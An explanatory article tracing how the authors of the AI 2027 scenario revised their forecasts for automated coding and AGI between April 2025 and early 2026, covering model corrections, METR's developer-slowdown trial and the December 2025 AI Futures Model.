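# How the authors of AI 2027 revised their AGI timelines after publication

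## What the April 2025 forecast said and how its dates should be read

*AI 2027* is a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. In the scenario, an AI company automates its own programming early in 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025 and released a new quantitative model that December. In 2026 they moved the forecasts earlier, by a year or more in April and slightly in August.

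That record could show that the forecasters changed their minds about as far as the evidence warranted, or that they moved the goalposts. Judging between the two requires knowing what they first predicted, and the scenario's title is a poor guide to that. When AI 2027 came out, none of the forecasters who gave a number thought there was at least a 50% chance that AI would take over coding by the end of 2027.

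*AI 2027* lists five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had worked on governance at OpenAI, and in 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI that was right on many points. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean handled the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text, and *AI 2027* credits him with the fun parts (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Two outside contributors helped with the dates. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines forecast, and the forecasting group FutureSearch supplied independent numbers, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page.

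In AI 2027, AI assistants speed up algorithmic progress by 50% by early 2026. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) lists the later milestones: a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, an AI vastly better than any human researcher in November, and general superintelligence in December. The story has two endings, and these dates belong to the one in which the company keeps racing rather than slowing down.

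### Milestones and measures

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a Superhuman Coder (SC) as an AI system that meets two conditions. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A firm with 100 engineers would need 3,000 agents, which together would do the coding of 90,000 top engineers. The definition doesn't require the system to decide which experiments are worth running. The forecast date is when the leading company has such a system internally, assuming no war, pandemic or deliberate slowdown before then.

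From December 2025, the forecasts used a less demanding main milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). It is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) formally defines AC as an AI that, running on 5% of the company's computing power, is as productive on its own as the company's human coders would be without AI. AC drops SC's thirtyfold requirements. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes SC as similar to AC but somewhat stronger, so a forecaster whose views had not changed would give AC the earlier date. Comparing an SC date from April 2025 with an AC date from 2026 therefore makes a delay look smaller than it was, or an advance look larger.

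A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has what the authors call research taste, the part of the job that an SC leaves to people. It chooses directions and experiments and learns from the results. Roughly, a company with a SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As with SC, the April 2025 definition included thirtyfold speed and numbers, which the December version dropped.

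The last two milestones reach beyond AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The authors' test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Superintelligence (ASI) is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that separates those humans from the median professional. The authors mostly avoid the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) because people define it so differently. Where it appears in their forecast histories, it means TED-AI, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states.

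Three measures recur in the arguments about these dates. The first is the time horizon, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds, on average, at four in five of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Lifland and Jurkovic started their forecast from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which was that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

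Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, so a coding uplift of 2x means coding goes twice as fast. The April 2025 forecast instead used an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which applies the same idea to algorithmic research as a whole. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI yields as much progress as five weeks without it. Coding uplift and research uplift can differ greatly. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that an SC would speed up writing code about a hundredfold but research only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and work out what to try next. They guessed research multipliers of 25 for a SAR and 2,000 for ASI.

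Effective compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the calculation, a company that adopts it doubles its effective compute without new hardware. This puts extra chips and better algorithms on a single scale of capability. Measuring it requires an agreed test of ability, and the choice of test affects the result.

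### Mode and median

A forecast of this sort is a lopsided probability distribution, because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but may take decades or never come. The table uses invented numbers to show the consequences.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 12% | 34% |
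| 2029 | 9% | 43% |
| 2030 | 8% | 51% |
| 2031 | 7% | 58% |
| Later (thinly spread) or never | 42% | – |

The mode is 2027, because no other year is more likely. The median is late 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 78% chance that the milestone will not be reached by the end of that year.

A median can move later even without evidence that AI progress has slowed. With the same numbers, if 2026 ends without the milestone, the 6% assigned to that year drops out, the other probabilities grow in proportion, and the median moves about five months later, from about November 2030 to about April 2031. A much larger shift needs another cause, such as new evidence or a change of method.

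Four kinds of date associated with *AI 2027* are easily confused. The scenario date is when a milestone occurs in one particular story, such as March 2027 for SC. The modal year is the one a forecaster considers most likely, which for the team was 2027 or close to it. A model's output is the date a simulation produces from the forecaster's parameter estimates. The all-things-considered median is the forecaster's own 50% date, after adjusting for whatever the model leaves out. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) notes that a single model run with every parameter at its median can give a noticeably different date from the median of many runs with randomly drawn parameters.

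The scenario and the modelling differ even on takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow. Its median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the scenario, and its 80% interval ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

### The forecasts at publication

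Lifland and Jurkovic built two models of when SC would arrive. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend until it reaches the level SC requires. Lifland thought that level was an 80% horizon of about ten years of work, which is some 16 doublings from the starting point of 15 minutes. At 4.5 months each, the authors' median estimate, those doublings would take about six years and end in 2031. Two further assumptions make the forecast earlier. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, in which case 16 doublings would take about three years. The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way. Jurkovic thought SC required a much shorter horizon of a month and a half of work, or about ten doublings. The simulated median was 2027 with either set of estimates.

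Their second model, benchmarks and gaps, begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks with objective scores. They extrapolated that AI systems would match the best humans on it in 2026. The model then adds the time needed to close the gaps between success on such a test and real work at an AI company, where codebases are huge and results aren't checked automatically. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress, and FutureSearch's to more than six. The simulation again shortens the total by assuming that AI helps speed up progress.

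| Forecast, April 2025 | Milestone | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, Lifland's estimates | SC | 2027 | 2025 to 2039 |
| Time-horizon extension, Jurkovic's estimates | SC | 2027 | 2025 to 2033 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, Lifland's estimates | SC | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, Jurkovic's estimates | SC | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, FutureSearch's estimates | SC | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 |
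| Kokotajlo, all things considered | SC | 2028 | – |
| Kokotajlo, all things considered | AGI | 2028 | – |
| Jurkovic, all things considered | SC | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland, all things considered | SC | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Lifland, all things considered | AGI | 2031 | – |
| FutureSearch, all things considered | SC | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Lifland's own date for SC is two or three years later than his models' output. He chose a later date because the framework might be poor or miss something, and because other rules of thumb also seemed to him to suggest a later date. He then added a year to get from SC to AGI. That extra year is easy to overlook. For example, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), which checked the forecasts a year later, uses SC as a proxy for AGI.

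FutureSearch used the same benchmarks-and-gaps method and roughly accepted the date for RE-Bench, so its extra years come from the gaps. Schwarz explained the group's differences in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. The largest, 14 months, was over feedback. AI systems learn to code partly from tests that mark their work right or wrong, and FutureSearch doubted that this would carry them far on work without such tests. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, producing or checking training examples for it can hardly go much faster. FutureSearch also allowed ten months more for unforeseen difficulties, eight more for large codebases and seven more for cost and speed. Neither side had much data on the gaps, and Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that they had estimated most of them much less rigorously than those for time horizon and for cost and speed. The five-year spread between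 forecasters using the same method suggests how much their estimates depended on judgement.

Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. It had been 2027 since the end of 2022, when he had just joined OpenAI. He gave the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as his main reason for the change, but added that it probably convinced him because events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland's median had been getting earlier. According to AI Futures Project's reconstruction, it was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in mid-2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 that December, and early versions of the timelines model helped bring it down to 2032. The same modelling work therefore helped move Kokotajlo's median later and Lifland's earlier, and by April 2025 they were three years apart.

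### Why the scenario stayed in 2027

Alexander explained the mismatch on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, but that 2027 was still his modal prediction and the date "would be annoying to change". The others, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario" and "not our precise median".

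The published intervals roughly support his description, which implies about a 20% chance of an outcome at least as fast as the scenario. Lifland's 80% interval for SC starts in 2026, meaning he gave a 10% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, which suggests a chance of roughly 10% to 20% by March 2027. FutureSearch's interval starts in 2027, so its chance of an outcome as fast as the scenario was nearer 10%.

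Lifland gave a fuller account in August 2026 in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The first draft dated from early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was still 2027. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late in the project, when moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast did affect the spacing of the milestones, but the two supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning and were not the source of the 2027 date. The models later gave 2027 as one of the most likely years, which lends the scenario some support. That agreement should not count for much, though, and an error in the models would not by itself invalidate the scenario.

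The team was open about its uncertainty, but more so in some places than in others. In the foreword to the PDF edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of the scenario guesswork and claim only that superintelligence by the end of the decade is "strikingly plausible". But the title included the year 2027, while the medians appeared in a long technical supplement and in Alexander's post. The team added a note about mode and median to the scenario's front page only in November 2025, and two months later conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

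## The move to later dates between April and November 2025

In the seven months after publication, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by about two years and Lifland's by about four. The table lists each change and the forecaster's stated reason. The entries for Kokotajlo and Lifland come mainly from the dated history that AI Futures Project later published, and Jurkovic's from a statement collected in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025).

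| Month in 2025 | Forecaster | Old AGI median | New AGI median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to the timelines model, and "downlift" |
| July | Jurkovic | About 3 years away | About 4 years away | Largely one new research result |
| August | Kokotajlo | 2028 | End of 2029 | Better models, and progress slightly slower than expected |
| November | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | About 2030 | Events somewhat slower than the scenario |
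| November | Lifland | 2033 | 2035 | Interim results from a new model |

The history counts a forecast that gives only a year as the middle of that year, so Kokotajlo's forecast moved about 18 months later in August and about six months later in November. The passing of time explains little of this, since a whole year without the milestone moved the median only five months later in the hypothetical distribution shown earlier.

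### Errors in the timelines model

Part of the move to later dates came from fixing mistakes in the April model, not from how fast AI was improving. Lifland published a first round of changes on 7 May and credited Peter Johnson, an outside critic, with suggesting or inspiring all of them. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder (SC) moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon version of the model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps version.

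The largest change concerned diminishing returns. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each further advance takes more work. The revised model assumes that every doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress, so if the first 100 units of work produced the current software, the next step takes another 100 and the one after that takes 200. AI that multiplies researchers' effort therefore produces less progress than in the April version. According to the appendix Lifland added to his and Jurkovic's forecast, this moved the time-horizon median 13 months later and the other median eight months later.

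Lifland also reduced the chance that time horizons grow superexponentially from the outset, from 45% to 25%, and let it rise as horizons lengthen. His argument for superexponential growth is that long tasks draw on the same planning skills as even longer ones, which is more convincing for tasks that take months than for tasks that take hours. The change added five months to the time-horizon median. The most likely year for SC moved from 2026 to 2027 in the time-horizon version, while 2027 and 2028 tied as most likely in the other version.

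A second critic was less forgiving. On 19 June a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argued that the model had a questionable structure and very little empirical support. One objection in titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, was to the superexponential curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, even an infinite number of doublings takes less than four years:

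4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user replaced the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond test, but the 10% figure still rests on judgement. They agreed that their original case for superexponential growth was underdeveloped. But they had come to think that 45% was too low, so this part of the dispute gave them no reason to choose later dates.

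Fixing a bug in the model did move the date. The model interpolates how much AI speeds up research between the present and the arrival of SC, and Lifland estimated a multiplier of about 1.1 for the present and 8.5 for SC's arrival. He had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which is AI's extra contribution and gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier and gave 3.06. When titotal ran the model backwards, it produced multipliers below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that AI was slowing research down at the time.

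Fixing the bug made Lifland's time-horizon median for SC nine months later. Together with the May changes and a few small ones, the fix moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

It is less clear how far Lifland's own forecast should have moved in response. His April date of 2030 for a superhuman coder (SC) already allowed for faults in the models, and the corrected output was close to it, so on that reasoning the errors justified only a small change. Yet his AGI median moved to roughly 2032 by late June and 2033 in July, which kept much of the old allowance on top of the corrected model. Some allowance still made sense, since fixing a bug doesn't show that the framework is sound, but it's hard to justify the whole two years by the corrections alone.

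### Developers who were slower with AI

Lifland's other reason in July was "downlift", the opposite of uplift, in which AI tools make people slower. METR had just found this effect in a randomised trial, reported by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. A typical project had over a million lines of code.

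The developers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which AI can increase without getting more done. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before the coin flip and measuring how long it took.

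| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before starting | 24% less |
| The developers, after finishing | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

So a task that would have taken two hours took about two hours and 23 minutes. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for that. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

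The result bears on the timelines model's assumption that AI speeds up research on the way to SC. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, six people including Lifland and Kokotajlo had together estimated a research multiplier of 1.09. Replacing this small boost with no boost or a slight slowdown changes the early years of the simulation very little. The developers' misjudgment matters more. They still believed AI had made them faster after it had made them slower, and forecasters who judge uplift from users' impressions could make the same mistake.

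The trial also suggested that the gap between benchmark performance and real work was wide. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone often got the core of a task right but left out documentation, tests or formatting that the project required. Benchmarks with automatic scoring can miss these omissions. A wider gap means more time between a high benchmark score and a superhuman coder.

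It is unclear how much the finding should change a forecast about AI companies. The trial was small, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They found evidence that AI slowed work down partly because the developers knew their projects well and the projects were large, and they thought AI might well speed up work on new or unfamiliar code. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although those who had were slowed down by a similar amount. The trial also tested the tools of early 2025, so it provided little evidence of how quickly they would improve.

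### Why faster progress led to later dates

METR's other measure, the time horizon, seemed to show the opposite. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reviewed the year's evidence in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He estimated that time horizons on METR's tasks had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. By that measure, progress was around 50% faster than its historical rate, but he still moved his forecast later.

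| Greenblatt's chance that AI can fully automate AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

This was because Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was quite possible. AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, and several were also training much larger models. He had seen a reasonable case that this would lead to a leap, with 50% time horizons of perhaps eight hours by August, but the leap didn't happen. He also suspected that much of the year's acceleration was a one-off gain from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and that progress had since been closer to the old rate. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

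His very early dates required AI to reach an 80% time horizon of one month by the start of 2028. For that, the doubling time would have to average 96 days, and he gave this a chance of about 25%. With a doubling time of 170 days, reaching the one-month horizon would take about four years, until 2029. He then expected about two more years before AI could automate research engineering, and roughly three to 18 months more before it could automate all of AI research. These central guesses add up to a date between late 2031 and early 2033.

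The same evidence made very late dates less plausible to Greenblatt, because steady progress counted against the idea that AI had nearly levelled off after GPT-4. His probability of AGI by 2033 therefore fell by only five percentage points. The probability he gave to the four years from 2029 to 2033 rose from 25% to 30%. He later told a reader of the Redwood Research blog that most of his update came from 2025 as a whole, and that GPT-5 had mainly prompted him to write it up.

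Greenblatt's doubling time of 135 days is close to the 4.5 months, or about 137 days, in *AI 2027*'s April model, although he was probably measuring the 50% horizon and the model used the 80% one. On this measure, the model had not overestimated progress in the first few months. But a forecaster can choose a later date without expecting benchmark scores to rise more slowly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. METR's trial was evidence for that view, and the bug was a fault in how the model turned a trend into a date.

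Kokotajlo discussed timelines with Greenblatt in August 2025, then recommended Greenblatt's analysis and agreed with its direction. Kokotajlo's median was now the end of 2029. He attributed the change to improved timelines models and "slightly slower than expected progress in general", but did not say how much each contributed.

Greenblatt listed two disagreements that help explain why Kokotajlo's date was still several years earlier. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that superexponential growth would cut the doubling time from 170 days to 85 before AI reached a one-month horizon, while Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%. The faster rate would bring the one-month horizon forward from 2029 to 2027. Greenblatt also thought the gap between one-month benchmark tasks and automated research engineering was larger than Kokotajlo did. Data from 2025 could not settle either disagreement, because no AI was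 close to a one-month horizon.

### Other forecasters in the same months

FutureSearch, whose April forecast had been the latest of the group, reviewed the evidence after six months, focusing on companies' priorities. In *AI 2027* the leading company puts vast resources into running AI agents for its own research, and FutureSearch asked which real companies were doing this. It judged that Anthropic was, through heavy internal use of its coding agent Claude Code. It found that OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumer products such as its Sora video app, xAI and Meta were also concentrating on consumers, and Google DeepMind had not changed much. It also considered Anthropic the company most likely to slow down for safety reasons.

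FutureSearch called this "light" evidence for a later takeoff, and that seems right. It consisted of brief impressions of strategy and did not measure how much AI was speeding up research at any of the companies. A company can also sell consumer products to pay for research. FutureSearch also counted the other forecasters' later dates as light evidence that its own had been directionally correct, but another forecaster's change of mind is weaker evidence than an event. It conceded that if the takeoff came in 2029 or 2032, the others would have been closer.

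The *AI 2027* revisions were part of a much wider shift, which Wiblin (2026), the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, described in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had persuaded many people around the start of 2025 that transformative AI was close. In the second half of the year opinion swung back, and forecasts became even later than before those models appeared. In October, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it would take about a decade to make AI agents really work.

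People who had never used the team's model also moved to later dates, which makes it less likely that the team's own shift came only from faults in that model. This isn't independent confirmation, because forecasters were looking at the same few results and reading one another's posts, and Kokotajlo's August figure came out of a conversation with Greenblatt. Moods can also change quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalled that another large shift was well under way by the time he published his explanation of the first.

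### The statements of November 2025

By November, Kokotajlo was saying publicly that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said the team's timelines were now a bit longer than at publication, and his usual answer had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". His median was only about half a year later than in August. Lifland moved his median from 2033 to 2035 the same month, based on interim results from a new forecasting model that the team would release in December.

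The team had already said in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that its members' medians ranged from roughly 2028 to 2033. Few visitors to the scenario's website would have seen that comment. On 22 November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

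The paragraph corrected the impression that the title gives but left out the medians. "Somewhat longer" fairly describes Kokotajlo's median of 2028 but understates Lifland's of 2031. The phrase linked to a web page about right-skewed histograms.

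## The timelines and takeoff model of December 2025

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, a single simulation that replaced the separate timelines and takeoff models from April. It predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the April timelines model had. The group attributed much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

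The three-to-five-year figure comes from comparing two models, both run with Lifland's estimates. The forecasters' own medians for AGI hardly changed in December. Lifland's stayed at about 2035, and Kokotajlo's went from about 2030 to December 2030.

### How the model works

The simulation runs a loop in which better AI speeds up research, research makes AI software more efficient, and more efficient software makes AI better. Projections of the leading company's computing power and human workforce are set outside the loop. In the simulation, the company divides its computing power in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders.

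Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, talked the model through with the team and summarised its equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the copy of the announcement on LessWrong. The core of it is three lines:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

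The exponent β sets how much harder research gets as software improves. Suppose β is 0.5 and a company permanently doubles its research effort. Software efficiency grows twice as fast at first. But once efficiency has quadrupled, the divisor has doubled, and growth is back at its old rate. The company has to keep adding effort to sustain the faster growth.

Experiment throughput is the amount of experimental work the company gets through, which depends on coding labour and on the computing power set aside for experiments. Both have diminishing returns. By default, four times as much coding labour counts as only twice as much, and ten times the computing power counts as about 4.5 times as much. The model then combines the two adjusted amounts:

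throughput = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ at about −0.155

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1. Because ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits what the other can achieve. Even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only to a certain point, since experiments still need chips to run on. The authors were very unsure where that point is. Their 90% interval ran from 2 to 201 times the normal rate of progress.

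The first of the model's three stages ends with the Automated Coder (AC). This is where METR's time horizon comes in, and its only job is to set how much effective compute an AC requires. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take METR's trend of time horizons by release date and convert the dates into effective compute, using the path that progress would have followed with human researchers alone.
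2. Extend the trend until it reaches the time horizon that the forecaster thinks an AC needs.
3. Read off the effective compute at that point, which becomes the requirement for AC.
4. Draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve has to match the coding uplift of today's AI and reach 100% at the AC requirement.

The forecaster also decides whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. Lifland and Kokotajlo both thought it did. Lifland's median for the current doubling time was 5.5 months, and he set the horizon required for AC at 125 years of work. In April he had thought ten years was enough for a superhuman coder (SC), a harder milestone, so the new requirement adds between three and four doublings. Kokotajlo considered 125 years "complete overkill" and set his own requirement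 lower.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Under the model's assumptions, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces each researcher it overtakes. The company's overall taste is the average across whoever remains, so it rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human.

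After that, in the third stage, the feedback loop runs without human researchers affecting its pace. Some simulations go from SAR to superintelligence within months. In others, the loop fizzles out, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available.

### From uncertain parameters to a distribution

A single run of the model uses one value for each parameter and gives one date. But Kwa counted 33 parameters, and the authors acknowledged that only some are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. So they used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they ran the model many times, each time with parameter values drawn at random from the ranges the forecaster considered plausible, and counted how often each date came up.

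A much smaller version of the model shows the effect. Suppose AC is 12, 15 or 18 doublings of the time horizon away, each doubling takes four, six or eight months, and all combinations are equally likely. The table gives the number of months until AC.

| Doublings needed | 4 months each | 6 months each | 8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 72 | 96 |
| 15 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 18 | 72 | 108 | 144 |

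The median of the nine results is 90 months. The fastest is 42 months below the median and the slowest is 54 months above it, even though both inputs were symmetrical, because multiplying uncertain quantities stretches the late side of the distribution.

The real model has a much longer tail, partly because it assumes that computing power and the workforce will grow more slowly in later years. Simulations that don't reach AC early therefore tend to reach it much later. With Lifland's estimates, the median for AC was late 2030 and the 90th percentile was 2062. Running more simulations makes the calculation of these percentiles more precise but adds no evidence about the parameters, and the spread mostly reflects the forecaster's uncertainty.

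### Why full coding automation moved later

The authors explained the shift by comparing single runs with every parameter set to Lifland's median. The April time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 if horizons grow superexponentially and in September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The new model predicted one in December 2031, about five years later than the first date and three and a quarter years later than the second. They broke down the five-year gap because the new model's median run is also superexponential.

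| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and workforce | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The largest item combines two changes. The December model uses the exponent β to represent diminishing returns, which the April model had not properly taken into account. It also has a lower estimate of how useful AI is on the way to SC. About half of that reduction came from fixing the interpolation bug described earlier, and the rest came from dropping an interpolation method that the authors now considered too optimistic.

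A smaller early speedup matters so much because most of the waiting happens early. For example, a milestone might take six years of research at the human pace, split into three steps of 24 months each. AI speeds up each step more than the last.

| Step | Speedup, optimistic case | Time taken | Speedup, cautious case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5x | 16 months | 1.2x | 20 months |
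| Second | 3x | 8 months | 1.5x | 16 months |
| Third | 6x | 4 months | 3x | 8 months |
| Total | | 28 months | | 44 months |

The milestone arrives 16 months later in the cautious case. Only four of those months come from the last step, which takes four months at a 6x speedup and eight months at half that speedup. Halving the 3x speedup in the middle step adds eight months.

Very little of the five-year change came from AI progress falling short of expectations. The authors attributed 0.6 years, about an eighth of the total, to 80% time horizons having grown more slowly than their April estimates implied. They added that this left out the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon. They said that improvements in the modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. The revision therefore mainly corrected mistakes they could have recognized in April, such as overlooking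 that experiments need chips.

The comparison also includes some change from before December, since its baseline is the model as published in April, before Lifland's corrections moved the time-horizon median to November 2029. The December model's date of December 2031 is roughly two years later than that corrected median, though the two are only loosely comparable because the median is taken over many simulations and the December model's date comes from a single run.

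The authors also revised the announcement's summary. In the earlier version, preserved in an episode of the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), they put the shift at "about 3 years" and attributed it "mostly" to lower expected speedups. On 8 January they corrected the comparison for SC, which made the new model's dates slightly later. The current version puts the shift at "about 3-5 years" and attributes it "in significant part" to the lower speedups.

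### What the forecasters concluded

Neither forecaster adopted the model's output unchanged. The table gives their medians from the December announcement and the figures the team published in January 2026.

| Median | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| AC, model output | 2029 | Late 2030 |
| AC, all things considered | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 in December, early 2032 in January |
| TED-AI, model output | – | About mid-2036 |
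| TED-AI, all things considered | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The model's website at first showed the results for Lifland's parameters by default, so visitors saw the later of the two sets of dates.

Lifland put AC about a year and a half later than the model did, mainly because he thought the model probably had faults he didn't know about. He had made the same allowance in April, and he now thought his April date had been closer to the truth than that model's. He wanted a smaller allowance this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. But he also added time because the model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and he suspected that a shortage of good data would slow progress. Together, the two adjustments were about as large as his April one. He gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085 or never.

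For TED-AI, Lifland adjusted in the other direction. The AI Futures Project explained in January that his median was about a year and a half earlier than the model's because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow. The model covers the automation of software research but leaves out AI that designs better chips, builds chip factories or automates the wider economy. He thought even a year might be long enough for these to make a substantial difference. An AI company with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs less computing power. The median dates for AC and TED-AI are more than five years apart in the model and less than three years apart in his forecast.

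The two adjustments are consistent with each other, since the omitted factors matter most after AI has automated coding. They also largely cancel out over the whole period, so the model's forecast differs from its main critic's much less on when AGI arrives than on how much of the time falls before and after AC.

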